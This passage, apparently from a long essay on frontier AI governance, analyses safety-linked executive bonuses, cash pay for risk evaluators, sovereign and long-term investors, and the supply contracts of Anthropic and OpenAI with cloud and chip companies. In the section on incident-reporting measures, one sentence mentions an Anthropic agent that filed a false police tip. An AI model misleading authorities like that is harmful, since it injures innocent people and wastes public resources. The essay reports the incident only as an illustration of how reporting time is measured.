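0.999^10 / (0.999^10 + 0.99^10) ≈ 52%

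After a decade, the directors have learned almost nothing about whether the executive is careful. If they had paid a $400,000 bonus for each year without a catastrophe, a careless executive's expected bonus would have been only $3,600 a year lower than a careful one's.

Because disasters are rare, boards look for more frequent events that might predict them, and can easily choose the wrong ones. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and an independent panel chaired by James Baker, the former secretary of state, found that BP had treated falling injury rates as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions. When the Deepwater Horizon blew up five years later, managers from BP and Transocean were on board, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to cause a lost day of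 work.

AI developers could make the same mistake by rewarding executives for reducing the number of offensive or false answers, which happen every day and are easy to count. That number might have little to do with whether anyone can steal a model or use it to build a weapon.

### What companies reward when they put AI in pay plans

Few companies mention AI in their executive pay plans. The pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 American shareholder statements filed in 2026 and found 58 companies that did, or about 2%. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* reports that only 12% of the 58, about seven companies, had a separate AI measure. Another 60% included AI in broader goals for technology or restructuring, and 28% considered it when judging an executive's individual performance.

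Most of these companies reward executives for putting AI to use. One industrial company replaced an ESG measure in its annual bonus with a measure of AI adoption, weighted at about 5%. A few plans mention governance, such as setting guidelines for AI use and managing its risks. Haggerty warns that adoption measures can reward a company for rolling out tools that its employees barely use.

The software company Salesforce has gone furthest in tying long-term pay to AI. Corporate Board Member describes a stock option award that depends half on recurring revenue from two of its products and half on "Agentic Work Units", a count of the tasks that AI agents complete for customers. An agent could presumably add to that count by sending a thousand unnecessary emails. An executive with this award would also have a reason to resist a safety check that slowed the agents down.

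Frontier AI developers do not seem to have tied executive pay to safety measures. The reported terms of the Anthropic founders' 2026 awards and of Musk's awards at SpaceX include no safety condition. OpenAI does not yet have to publish what it pays its executives, and at Meta the proposal to link pay to child safety came from shareholders. Anthropic is probably the best placed to adopt such a link first, because a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the board.

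### Measures for an AI developer, and who could check them

A developer could start by tying executive pay to precautions and responses to small incidents, which happen often enough to measure. Each measure needs a definition that is hard to game.

| Measure | How an executive could improve the score without improving safety | A better version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit findings closed | Fix many trivial faults, or press the auditor to record fewer serious ones | Count only serious findings still open after a deadline, and let the auditor decide when each is closed |
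| Time to report incidents | Avoid looking for incidents, if the clock starts on discovery | Start the clock when the incident happens, and have outsiders search a sample of the logs |
| Safeguards tested before release | Choose easy tests, or call a new model a minor update | Have outsiders choose some of the tests and decide which releases count |

Reporting time seems the most promising measure because outsiders can check the dates. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the US government's AI task force told developers in October 2026 to report incidents, so companies will need to keep such records anyway. It matters a great deal when the clock starts. If Anthropic had reported its agent's false police tip a day after finding it, a clock that started on discovery would have shown one day, and one that started with the incident would have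 shown about two months. Executives are rewarded for searching the logs sooner only if the clock starts with the incident. The measure should also require a minimum amount of searching, because a company that finds nothing has no reporting times to average.

Tests before release are more closely related to the dangers that critics fear most, but a pay measure based on them is only as good as the tests. A pay committee of non-specialists would struggle to tell a demanding test from an easy one, and an executive whose bonus depends on the results would be a poor adviser.

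A voluntary accord between the White House and six companies could provide the missing checks. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in early December 2026 to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim for an independent committee of each board to meet by then to review compliance.

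These dates suit pay committees. Transocean's committee set its bonus targets each February, and an AI developer whose financial year ends in December could set its own in February 2027, just after the board review. The developer's pay committee could ask the auditor to confirm the safety scores, much as accountants check the profit figures that determine the rest of the bonus. A serious finding that remained unresolved for too long could reduce the multiplier.

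The accord has weaknesses as a basis for pay. Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company also hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to write a report that costs the client's chief executive a million dollars. The board committee could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor itself, agreeing on the fee for several years and publishing the reasons for any dismissal. Even these steps would offer limited protection at SpaceX, where Musk's votes elect the directors.

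### How a bonus compares with a shareholding

A 20% safety weight on a $2 million bonus puts $400,000 at stake. If the executive also owns $10 billion of the company's shares, a 1% rise in the share price is worth $100 million, or 250 times as much. An early product launch that raised the share price by 0.004% would make up for losing the whole safety portion of the bonus.

Each of Anthropic's founders holds nearly twice that much stock, and Musk far more, so no ordinary bonus will change how they weigh safety against growth. A board would have to make billions of dollars of their pay depend on safety to compete with the shares they already own. Safety-linked pay is better suited to employed executives. If 20% of an executive's $16 million share award depended on safety, $3.2 million would be at stake, as much as the executive would lose on the award if the share price fell 20%. Boards could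 also link pay to safety for the managers who run testing and security, though they hold shares too. A 1% change in share price would change the value of the average Anthropic employee's reported $44 million of equity by $440,000, slightly more than the safety part of the $2 million bonus.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Some people who work on AI risk have proposed that developers pay safety evaluators in cash instead of shares, without changing the total amount. Developers pay much of their staff's compensation in shares, including that of the people who judge whether a model is safe to build or release. These employees most need to be impartial, but shares may fall if the company stops a release, so an evaluator who reports a danger can lose a large sum by doing the job properly.

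One objection to paying evaluators in cash is that evaluators with shares are more convincing. If someone who stands to lose $5 million says that a release should stop, colleagues can see that the warning is sincere. Evaluators paid on the same terms as everyone else may also seem like colleagues rather than outside inspectors, which could make the company readier to accept a costly decision. Supporters of cash pay reply that the response to a risk estimate should not depend on the evaluator's apparent loyalty or financial sacrifice. Ideally, the company would have decided in advance what to do at each level of risk. Real companies fall short of that, so the objection has some force, but an evaluator's credibility helps only if the evaluator speaks up, and owning shares makes that less likely.

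Replacing evaluators' shares with cash would cost less than it might seem. Suppose an evaluator earns $900,000 a year, two-thirds of it in shares. Replacing the shares would take another $600,000 a year in cash, or $60 million for a hundred evaluators, which is a tiny part of what Anthropic raised in November. The proposal doesn't require replacing the shares of thousands of engineers, which would cost far more.

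Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. The people who run the tests are easy to identify, but a chief executive who can overrule them also evaluates risk, and usually holds the most shares. Researchers' pay would have to change each time they moved between building models and testing them, which might discourage good people from taking testing jobs. Listing the people who make these decisions would be useful even if nobody's pay changed, because a developer ought to know who they are.

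A more radical suggestion is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right, and then award a huge prize. This would exclude anyone who needs a salary, and could leave the rest dependent on funders with their own interests. Catastrophes are also rare, and an evaluator whose warning prevents one may never be able to prove it.

Evaluators who already own shares would still have a conflict of interest if only their future pay changed. A developer could ask them to sell their shares as lock-ups expire, or swap unvested shares for cash of equal value. This rule could be borrowed from financial auditing, where accountants who audit a listed American company may not own its shares. It would be the opposite of a chief executive's long holding period, because evaluators have to report what the tests found even if the share price falls.

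## Choosing sovereign funds and other long-term investors

A board that defers executive pay for ten years still answers to shareholders, some of whom may want to sell next month. A private developer can choose its shareholders, because nobody can buy into a funding round without its consent. After a listing, anyone can buy shares, though the company can still choose the buyers of large blocks, as Anthropic did when it sold non-voting shares to chip and cloud companies.

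### How long-holding investors change a company

An investor's legal form is a poor guide to its patience. In *Identifying and Attracting the “Right” Investors*, Bushee (2004) sorted American institutions by how often they traded and how large a stake they took in each company.

| Type | Share of institutions, 1983–2002 | Example (2001 figures) | Part of portfolio sold each quarter | Average stake in a company |
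| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transient | 31% | Numeric Investors, a quantitative fund manager | 73.7% | 0.4% |
| Dedicated | 8% | Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company | 0.6% | 10.9% |
| Quasi-indexer | 61% | CalPERS, California's public pension fund | 8.0% | 0.8% |

About 30% of pension funds and endowments were transient, not far below the 37% of investment advisers. A developer that chooses a pension fund over a fund manager may therefore not get a more patient investor.

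Bushee had used the same categories in *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior* (1998). He studied companies between 1983 and 1994 that could avoid a drop in annual earnings by cutting research and development. Managers were less likely to make the cut when institutions owned more of the company, but significantly more likely to when transient institutions held a very large part of the shares. A few transient institutions among the shareholders therefore seem harmless.

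*Short-Term Investors, Long-Term Investments, and Firm Value* (Cremers, Pareek and Sautner, 2017) tests whether short-term investors change how companies behave or simply prefer companies that always hit their targets. It studies companies that had just grown large enough to join the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies. Joining brings in many short-term investors, who leave over about three years, but it provides no new information about the business. While these investors held shares, companies were more likely to cut research and report surprisingly good earnings. When institutions had held a company's shares for 0.69 years less on average (one standard deviation), its market value rose 13% relative to its book value. Most of that gain disappeared the next year, and the investors who stayed bore the loss.

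The effect was small, about 7% of a standard deviation in the yearly change in research. The temporary price rise appeared only at companies that few analysts followed, and a leading AI developer is unlikely to be one of them.

In *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013) report more favourable evidence on fast traders. They followed 803 American companies from 1991 to 1999 and counted their patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Where institutions owned an extra 10 percentage points of the shares, companies had about 7% more of these weighted patents, enough to take the average company from 176 to 188. Institutions might have been picking inventive companies, so the researchers also looked at additions to the S&P 500 index, which raise institutional ownership for other reasons, and still found the link with patents.

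Transient and dedicated institutions had about the same effect, and quasi-indexers had none. Aghion and colleagues suggest that an investor needs either a stake large enough to command attention or a believable threat to sell, and that quasi-indexers have neither. This is compatible with Bushee's result, because a company could cancel a project in a bad year and still be inventive overall. Bushee looked at companies about to miss an earnings target, whereas Aghion and colleagues measured how many useful patents companies got from a given amount of research over a decade.

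They think institutions help mainly by protecting managers from the consequences of bad luck. In a smaller sample of about 250 companies, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after a fall in profit if institutions owned more of the shares. The same protection might help a chief executive who delays a launch for safety, if shareholders can tell that the delay is a precaution and not a sign of failure.

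*Do long-term investors improve corporate decision making?* (Harford, Kecskés and Mansi, 2018) provides the most favourable evidence for patient owners. It found that long-term investors reduced earnings manipulation and financial fraud, discouraged several kinds of investment, and raised payouts to shareholders. Innovation and profitability rose, and risk fell. The Foster School of Business's *The Virtue of Patience* adds that defaults and bankruptcies became less common. Less fraud is good for outsiders as well as shareholders. The effect of lower investment is harder to judge, because a developer that spends less may build data centres more slowly but also do less safety research.

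In this study, "long-term" investors are those who intend to hold their shares for more than a year and trade infrequently, according to Virginia Tech's *Forever investors boost shareholder return*. In the sample that Cremers and colleagues used, institutions had held a typical company's shares for an average of only 1.3 years. These studies compare investors who stay for months with investors who stay for a few years, so they offer little guidance on what an owner would do about an accident ten years away.

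Impatient investors can also be useful. Giannetti and Yu (2020), in *Adapting to Radical Change*, studied American manufacturers between 1981 and 2011 after large cuts in import tariffs, which exposed them to foreign competitors. Sales growth, which averaged 9%, dropped by 2.3 percentage points less at companies with one standard deviation more short-term ownership. These companies also kept investing more, launched more new products, replaced more executives, and were more profitable and more highly valued in later years.

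Giannetti and Yu attribute this to the threat of a sell-off. Short-term investors sell as soon as a company might be in trouble, so managers hurry to show that they are adapting, while long-term investors wait to see what happens. The benefit for sales was larger where the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price, which supports this explanation. Giannetti and Yu take no position on whether short-term owners help in normal times.

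AI developers have few normal times, since a rival may release a better model every few months. Their shareholders might therefore benefit if some of the other investors are impatient, but people outside the company might not. The manufacturers survived by launching products and expanding quickly, but an AI developer that rushes out a model to reassure its investors has less time to test it.

### What lets sovereign funds wait

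Sovereign wealth funds look like the investors most likely to stay patient for decades. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) counts between 40 and 70 of them, depending on the definition, and cites an estimate that they held more than $5 trillion in 2012. Abu Dhabi, Norway and Qatar built their funds from oil revenue, China and Singapore from trade surpluses, and other states from the sale of public companies.

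*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) points out that a sovereign fund usually has no pensions to pay, no departing clients to repay and little need for ready cash. Such a fund can also afford a stake large enough for a company's managers to notice.

How long a sovereign fund can wait depends on its purpose. Some funds save for future generations. The Pacific nation of Kiribati set one up in 1956 with a tax on guano, a fertiliser made of bird droppings. The guano ran out in 1979, but by the time Bernstein and colleagues wrote, the fund was worth ten times the country's annual output, and its income supplied 30% of government revenue. Other funds are meant to steady the national budget, so they must pay out in bad times. Norway had no such fund when its oil revenue fell from about $11.2 billion in 1985 to $2.4 billion in 1988. Still others are holding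 companies for stakes that the government considers strategic.

For a fund that has to support a budget, a rough estimate of patience is

years it can wait ≈ assets it can sell easily / yearly withdrawals

Suppose a $300 billion fund has $180 billion in listed shares and bonds and the rest in private companies and property. If the government withdraws $60 billion a year, the fund runs out of easily sold assets in three years, leaving aside investment returns. It then has to sell its stakes in private companies and its property at whatever price it can get. If the government withdraws $6 billion a year, the easily sold assets last thirty years. A recession could lower the oil price and the value of AI shares at the same time, so the government might need the money just when the fund would have to sell at low prices.

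### Political control and its cost

Politicians can shorten a fund's horizon even when the budget is healthy. Bernstein and colleagues compared funds that involved political leaders in their management with funds that used external managers. An early version of the study covered 2,662 investments, according to the NBER's summary (2009). Funds with politicians involved were much more likely to invest at home and tended to buy into industries where share prices were high relative to profits. Those valuations then fell over the following year. Funds with external managers bought into cheaper industries, whose valuations rose.

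The researchers could not establish that the politicians caused the difference. A government that wants a fund to support local industry may put ministers on its board for that reason, and funds with stated development goals did invest more at home. The pattern is still a warning for AI developers, whose shares are expensive and politically fashionable. A minister who wants the country to own a piece of the AI boom may want to get out once it becomes an embarrassment. (External managers bring horizons of their own, which depend on how the fund hires and pays them.)

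Bortolotti and colleagues compared 1,018 purchases of listed companies' shares by sovereign funds with 5,975 by private financial investors between 1980 and 2012. When a purchase became public, the share price rose by an average of 0.84% more than expected if the buyer was a sovereign fund, against 4.82% if it was a private investor. Much of the gap arose because sovereign funds chose larger companies and bought smaller stakes. After the researchers allowed for this, a difference of 1.31 percentage points remained, worth more than $60 million to the average company. Over the next three years, profitability and sales growth at companies that sovereign funds had invested in also declined relative to companies with new private investors.

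The difference should have gone the other way if patience alone made a good owner. The discount was larger when funds under strict government control bought larger stakes, and when a fund took a seat on the board. It was smaller for more independent funds, especially Norway's. A related paper, *Taming Leviathan* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss, 2019), found that funds from autocracies could reduce the discount by staying passive, for example by buying small stakes, while funds from democracies reduced it by taking an active role. Veljko Fotak, who worked on both studies, concludes that policy should treat sovereign funds individually (University at Buffalo, 2015).

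These results measure value to shareholders. An owner that made a company spend more on safety than its competitors might also lower its share price, and outsiders would welcome that spending. But the researchers attribute their results to political interference, and there is no reason to expect a government's aims for a foreign company to include the safety of outsiders.

### Sovereign stakes in frontier developers

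Four state investors stand out among the backers of American frontier developers. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is Qatar's sovereign fund. Singapore owns GIC, which manages much of the country's reserves, and Temasek, an investment company. Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded MGX in 2024 specifically to invest in AI. MGX's chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates.

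| Investor | Developer | Funding rounds it joined, with the size of the whole round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MGX | OpenAI | $6.6 billion, October 2024 |
| MGX | xAI, now part of SpaceX | $6 billion, December 2024 |
| MGX | Anthropic | $30 billion, February 2026 |
| QIA | xAI, now part of SpaceX | $6 billion, December 2024 |
| QIA | Anthropic | $13 billion, September 2025 |
| GIC | Anthropic | $13 billion, September 2025; $30 billion, February 2026, as joint leader |
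| Temasek | Anthropic | $30 billion, February 2026 |

The table does not list all of their purchases. The developers announced the size of each round but not how much each fund contributed, so the funds' stakes are hard to determine. They are probably small, since the February round valued Anthropic at $380 billion and all the investors in that round together bought about 7.9% of the company. None of the four funds is known to have a seat on a frontier developer's board.

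Large investors in private companies often negotiate a right to see regular financial reports, but such rights normally end when the company lists. Any such rights these funds had at Anthropic or xAI would then have ended, leaving them with the accounts that every shareholder can read. A fund that wanted to know about failed safety tests would have needed to negotiate a separate right to that information that continued after the listing.

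These funds have not yet had to show patience with their AI investments, because the developers' valuations have mostly risen. None of the funds sold in Anthropic's November offering. Their behavior as the lock-up expires, and especially after a large fall in the price, will be much better evidence of their patience.

Singapore owns both GIC and Temasek, and their behaviour in the 2008 financial crisis gives some idea of how sovereign funds might differ. GIC bought into the Swiss bank UBS as the crisis began and still held a large stake nine years later, when it sold about half at a loss. Temasek bought into the American bank Merrill Lynch at about the same time. Bank of America then took over Merrill Lynch, and Temasek had sold its shares by the spring of 2009, near the bottom of the market.

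### A checklist for choosing an investor

A developer can put the same five questions to a sovereign fund, a pension fund or an endowment.

| Question | Good sign | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does the investor owe, and when? | Small, predictable withdrawals that it can meet from other assets | A budget that depends on the fund when oil prices fall, or clients who can leave at short notice |
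| How can it get out? | It agrees to hold for years after a listing and to sell gradually | A right to make the developer buy back its shares or list by a certain date |
| What can it vote on? | Few votes, or votes that the fund casts under a published policy | A veto over budgets or the choice of chief executive, with no duty to explain its use |
| What does the state behind it want? | Savings for future generations, under independent managers | Chips, data centres or military uses of the developer's models |
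| What did it do in past crashes? | It held on, or bought more, for reasons it can explain | It sold near the bottom, or has never faced a large loss |

Exit rights deserve the closest reading, because the contract settles them in advance. If an investor has a right to its money back in year five, the developer might have to go public early or take on debt to repay it, even if the investor has a thirty-year outlook. A government's aims are harder to write into a contract, and they can change when a new government takes office.

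A fund could score well on all five questions and still care only about returns, though some of the largest funds come close to being universal owners.

### Safety conditions and foreign influence

No sovereign fund appears to have announced that it made safety a condition of investing in a frontier developer. Such a condition would not be hard to draft. A fund could promise $5 billion, pay $2 billion at once, and hold back the rest until an outside auditor confirmed that the developer had completed its planned tests on every model it released. The fund would have to accept the auditor's verdict, so that it could not use the condition to renegotiate the price.

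Such a condition works only if the developer cannot easily replace the money. When investors are competing to get into a round, the developer can turn to another investor. OpenAI was in a weaker position at the start of December 2026, when it was still short of its fundraising target. A fund offering $5 billion could probably have asked for substantial conditions, but it could also have asked for a lower price or a data centre in its own country, and a finance ministry might well prefer either.

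American law makes it harder for a foreign fund to press for safety. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can review even a small stake in a company with critical technology if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to unpublished technical information, or a say in important decisions about the technology. An investor who wanted to check a developer's safety work would need at least one of these rights. Funds that want to avoid a review will tend to stay passive, which still lets them provide long-term capital but leaves them little ability to oversee the developer.

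The government has good reason for the rule, because a board seat that lets a fund ask about safety tests also lets it learn how the developer trains its models. A foreign state may want that knowledge for its military or its own AI companies. Developers have made similar judgments. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, but a company owned by Mubadala bought about $500 million worth.

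A year later, Anthropic itself decided to seek money from the Gulf. In a memo to staff that WIRED published in July 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that this would probably enrich dictators. He disliked this, but thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without the region's capital. He wanted purely financial investments, and warned that a fund could still gain some soft power over the company if the company hoped it would invest again.

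That risk remains even when a fund has no votes, and it grows with the developer's need for money. A developer could limit the risk by publishing the terms and by taking modest sums from many funds, so that it could do without any one of them. Non-voting shares with a long lock-up and no access to technical information seem the safest way to take a foreign government's money, though someone else would then have to press the developer on safety.

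## Judging the stakes that cloud and chip companies hold in AI developers

Cloud and chip companies are among the largest investors in Anthropic and OpenAI. They can often wait longer than a fund for their shares to pay off, because they also earn money whenever the developer rents their computers or buys their chips. But this second income also means that a supplier that may be happy to wait ten years for a dividend wants the developer to use a lot of computing power in the meantime.

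### Why a supplier can afford to wait

Corporate venture capital is investment by an industrial company in younger businesses. *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation*, by Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian (2014), compares it with independent venture funds. An independent fund raises money from clients and usually has to close within ten years, or twelve at most. A corporate investor spends its parent's money and has no fixed end date. Its managers mostly earn a salary and a bonus tied to the parent's results, while independent managers typically keep a fifth of the profits from their investments. The parent also knows the technology, so it has a better chance of telling a good project that is running late from a hopeless one.

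Chemmanur and colleagues studied 2,129 venture-backed companies that listed between 1980 and 2004, of which 462 had at least one corporate investor. In the three years before listing, these 462 companies produced 26.9% more patents than the rest, and each patent received 17.6% more citations from later patents. In the four years from the listing, they produced 44.9% more patents. They were also younger, riskier and less profitable, so the corporate investors had not simply bought into mature businesses.

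The corporate investors might still have just been good at picking inventive companies. To check, Chemmanur and colleagues looked at all venture-backed companies, including those that never listed. Companies whose first investor was corporate had similar patent records at the time of the investment to those whose first investor was independent, but built stronger records over the next five years. This suggests that the corporate investors helped, though the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out that these investors picked more promising companies. Companies did better when their technology was close to the business of the investor's parent company and when investors gave them more time to recover from setbacks, as corporate investors tended to do.

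An investor that tolerates setbacks might also tolerate a launch delayed by safety tests. But patents measure invention rather than caution. The average company in the sample also had $110 million of assets, far less than Anthropic now spends on computing in a week.

Corporate patience also has limits. Ma's *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* found that companies start venture arms after their own innovation has declined and close them when it recovers. Amazon and Google both sell models that compete with Anthropic's, and might lose interest in Anthropic if their own became clearly better. Zhang's *From Failure to Innovation* (2025) found that parent companies learn from the start-ups they back even when those start-ups fail. This helps explain why they tolerate failure, but it also means a failure hurts the investor less than it hurts the developer. *Dumb money or smart money*,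 a statistical review of earlier studies, found that the funded ventures captured significantly less of the value than their corporate investors did.

### Reading the contracts beneath a stake

At the IPO's offer price, Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion and Google's 13.4% stake about $147 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). These percentages are a poor measure of influence, which depends on the terms of the shares and on the supply contracts signed alongside them.

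The strategic partners' Class N shares have no general vote but usually gain one when sold to an outside buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Google therefore cannot vote against a director who delays a model, but it can sell its shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that the shares seven suppliers and chipmakers bought beside the public offering carry no lock-up, although securities law restricts their resale for a time. These investors have made less of a commitment to hold their shares than Anthropic's staff, most of whose shares are locked up in stages.

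Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon's stake to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps give Anthropic little protection. Amazon's stake is 14.6%, above its cap, presumably because the cap uses a wider count of shares. Amazon also holds notes, a form of loan, with $6.2 billion in principal. It can convert them into shares at about $3.37 each, a twenty-fifth of the offer price, but only as room opens up under its cap. Full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6%. When the notes fall due, Amazon can instead ask for repayment, either in cash or as a reduction in what it owes Anthropic under other contracts.

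Most of the pressure on Anthropic comes from what it has promised to buy and what it must do to get more funding.

| Company | Stock bought in November 2026 | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | Further funding, and what unlocks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | None | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | Up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as computing capacity reaches set levels |
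| Google | $10 billion | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Up to $10 billion, if Anthropic meets revenue targets and conditions in its computing contracts |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | At least $47.2 billion by June 2033 | None reported |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | Rent of about $125.2 billion over five years | Up to $42 billion of credit, for rent only |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Payment for chips under a July 2026 supply agreement | Up to $2.5 billion, as AMD's chips are delivered and put to use |

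The four sums in the third column add up to about $404 billion, or about 45% of Anthropic's total commitments of roughly $900 billion. The other buyers in November were Nvidia ($10 billion), Micron ($1 billion) and TSMC ($500 million).

Much of the $26 billion that the seven companies paid was money they had already promised. Zinner calculates that Google's and AMD's purchases, $12.5 billion together, reduced what Anthropic could later draw from them by the same amount. Cape Fear Advisors link Nvidia's $10 billion to an agreement from 2025. If both are right, at most $3.5 billion was new. The sale still lengthened Anthropic's horizon somewhat, because it turned conditional promises into cash that Anthropic can spend without meeting further targets.

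### Which terms press for growth

Google's remaining investment in Anthropic depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. If the target were $60 billion and a three-month safety delay left revenue at $57 billion, Google could postpone its payment just when the delay had made money tighter. Anthropic says it has beaten its targets in the past (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Outsiders cannot judge how demanding the targets are, because Anthropic blacked out the figures in the contracts it published (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

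Amazon's and AMD's conditions depend on computing capacity instead. They don't penalise a developer for taking longer to test a finished model, but they do reward it for installing more chips sooner. Amazon's offer also expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That would be May 2029 if the listing counts as one.

All this conditional money, $27.5 billion excluding Broadcom's credit, matters less to Anthropic than it would to a poorer company. A developer with three months of cash would find the same conditions much harder to ignore. Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and kept about $117 billion from the November sales. It could lose the whole $27.5 billion and still cover more than three years of commitments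 at the coming year's rate of $70.7 billion, leaving aside its other costs.

Minimum purchases are a heavier burden. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft their minimums whether or not it uses the computers. It can leave these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, although it can also cancel any Microsoft capacity that is never delivered. A pause in training would therefore save Anthropic much less than it might expect, and it would have to keep paying without revenue from new models.

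The same clause gives the suppliers less reason to worry about a pause. If Anthropic stopped training for six months, Google would still receive its minimum payment and would lose only the sales above it. Long contracts also protect the developer from being outbid by a rival for computing power next year, which helps a company planning a long research programme. On balance, though, these contracts commit the developer to growth, because a company that has promised to pay $900 billion has to find customers who will pay it more than that.

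Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, which both runs data centres and develops its own models, are more flexible. Anthropic expects to spend about $3.1 billion a month under them once all the capacity arrives in December 2026. From early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. The right to cancel helps a developer that might need to slow down, but it also lets a supplier that is a rival cut off the developer's capacity.

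As a compromise, a developer could negotiate a contract that postpones minimum payments and revenue targets for up to six months if an independent auditor confirms that the developer has paused for safety. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $16.5 billion a year. Delaying half a year's payments by six months would cost Google about $200 million at 5% interest, provided Anthropic still paid in full. The supplier would lose less from idle computers if it could rent them to someone else during the pause. None of the reported contracts includes such a clause.

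### Conditions attached to OpenAI's money

Amazon's investment in OpenAI was linked unusually directly to AI progress. Amazon invested $15 billion early in 2026 and promised another $35 billion tied to two milestones, a public listing and a major breakthrough in AI. By the end of July, it had paid the full $50 billion, although OpenAI had reached neither milestone, according to a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI* (2026). Amazon's stake is about 5%.

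While those conditions applied, they gave OpenAI a reason to go public and reach a breakthrough sooner, but no reward for doing either safely. Amazon removed that pressure by paying early. Its decision also shows that an investor may waive a milestone when it has other reasons to invest. Lee's *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (2026) describes the investment as exchanging capital for computing demand and growth in Amazon's cloud business. Amazon's cloud arm also became the exclusive outside provider for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies' AI agents, according to Darth Sahara's *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

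Amazon's preferred shares in OpenAI will convert into common stock when OpenAI lists, and Amazon expects a lock-up after that, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese summary of Amazon's quarterly report. In this respect, Amazon has promised OpenAI more patience than the seven November buyers promised Anthropic.

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest outside shareholder after the 2025 reorganisation. Under their October 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft would keep exclusive cloud rights to OpenAI's programming interface, and a share of OpenAI's revenue, until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. This condition gave OpenAI a financial reason to reach the milestone early and Microsoft a reason to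 dispute that it had been reached.

Microsoft's exclusive rights then obstructed Amazon's deal with OpenAI. Microsoft considered legal action over the deal, but in April 2026 it and OpenAI renegotiated their contract so that Amazon and other cloud companies could serve OpenAI. Amazon agreed to pay in full only after that change. A developer that grants one investor exclusive rights may have to buy them back before it can raise money from another.

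In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In February 2026, it agreed to put $30 billion into the same funding round as Amazon. The original plan would have pushed OpenAI harder towards rapid construction, because each stage of funding depended on OpenAI installing more of Nvidia's own products.

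### Circular sales and weaker discipline

The best argument for supplier investment is that it paid for computing power before revenue from customers could. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, and investors had to cover the difference. Suppliers were well placed to do so because they could see demand for their machines across the industry and could earn part of their return from developers' future purchases. At Anthropic they also accepted shares without votes, and few other investors could have supplied as much money while asking for so little formal control.

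Critics object that some of this money returns to the supplier, which buys a developer's shares and then sells the developer products paid for with the proceeds. The chips are real and do useful work, but these sales are weaker evidence of demand than sales to a customer who raised the money elsewhere.

Circular sales can also keep the developer's share price too high. Suppose a supplier pays $10 billion for shares worth $8 billion, and in return the developer buys $10 billion of the supplier's chips that it would otherwise have bought from someone else. If the supplier earns 30 cents of profit per dollar of sales, it loses $2 billion on the shares but makes $3 billion on the chips, for a net gain of $1 billion. A pension fund that paid the same price for the shares would lose $2 billion. A supplier therefore has less reason to resist a high price than the financial investors who balked at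 OpenAI's in the autumn of 2026.

Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is the most circular of those in the table. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and will accept notes in place of up to $42 billion of rent, about a third of the total. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years. A developer that used this credit during a slow year would need even more revenue later to repay it.

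Anthropic depends less on circular finance than it used to. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $17.0 billion and its computing and infrastructure costs were $9.9 billion, or 58 cents for every dollar of revenue. Customers were therefore paying for the computers, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both suppliers and customers, since they buy Anthropic's models for their own products.

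Suppliers also have a direct interest in how much computing power the developer uses. Suppose that a supplier owns a fraction s of the developer and earns a profit of m on each dollar of sales. If the developer spends a dollar on computing that it does not need, the supplier's gain is

m − s

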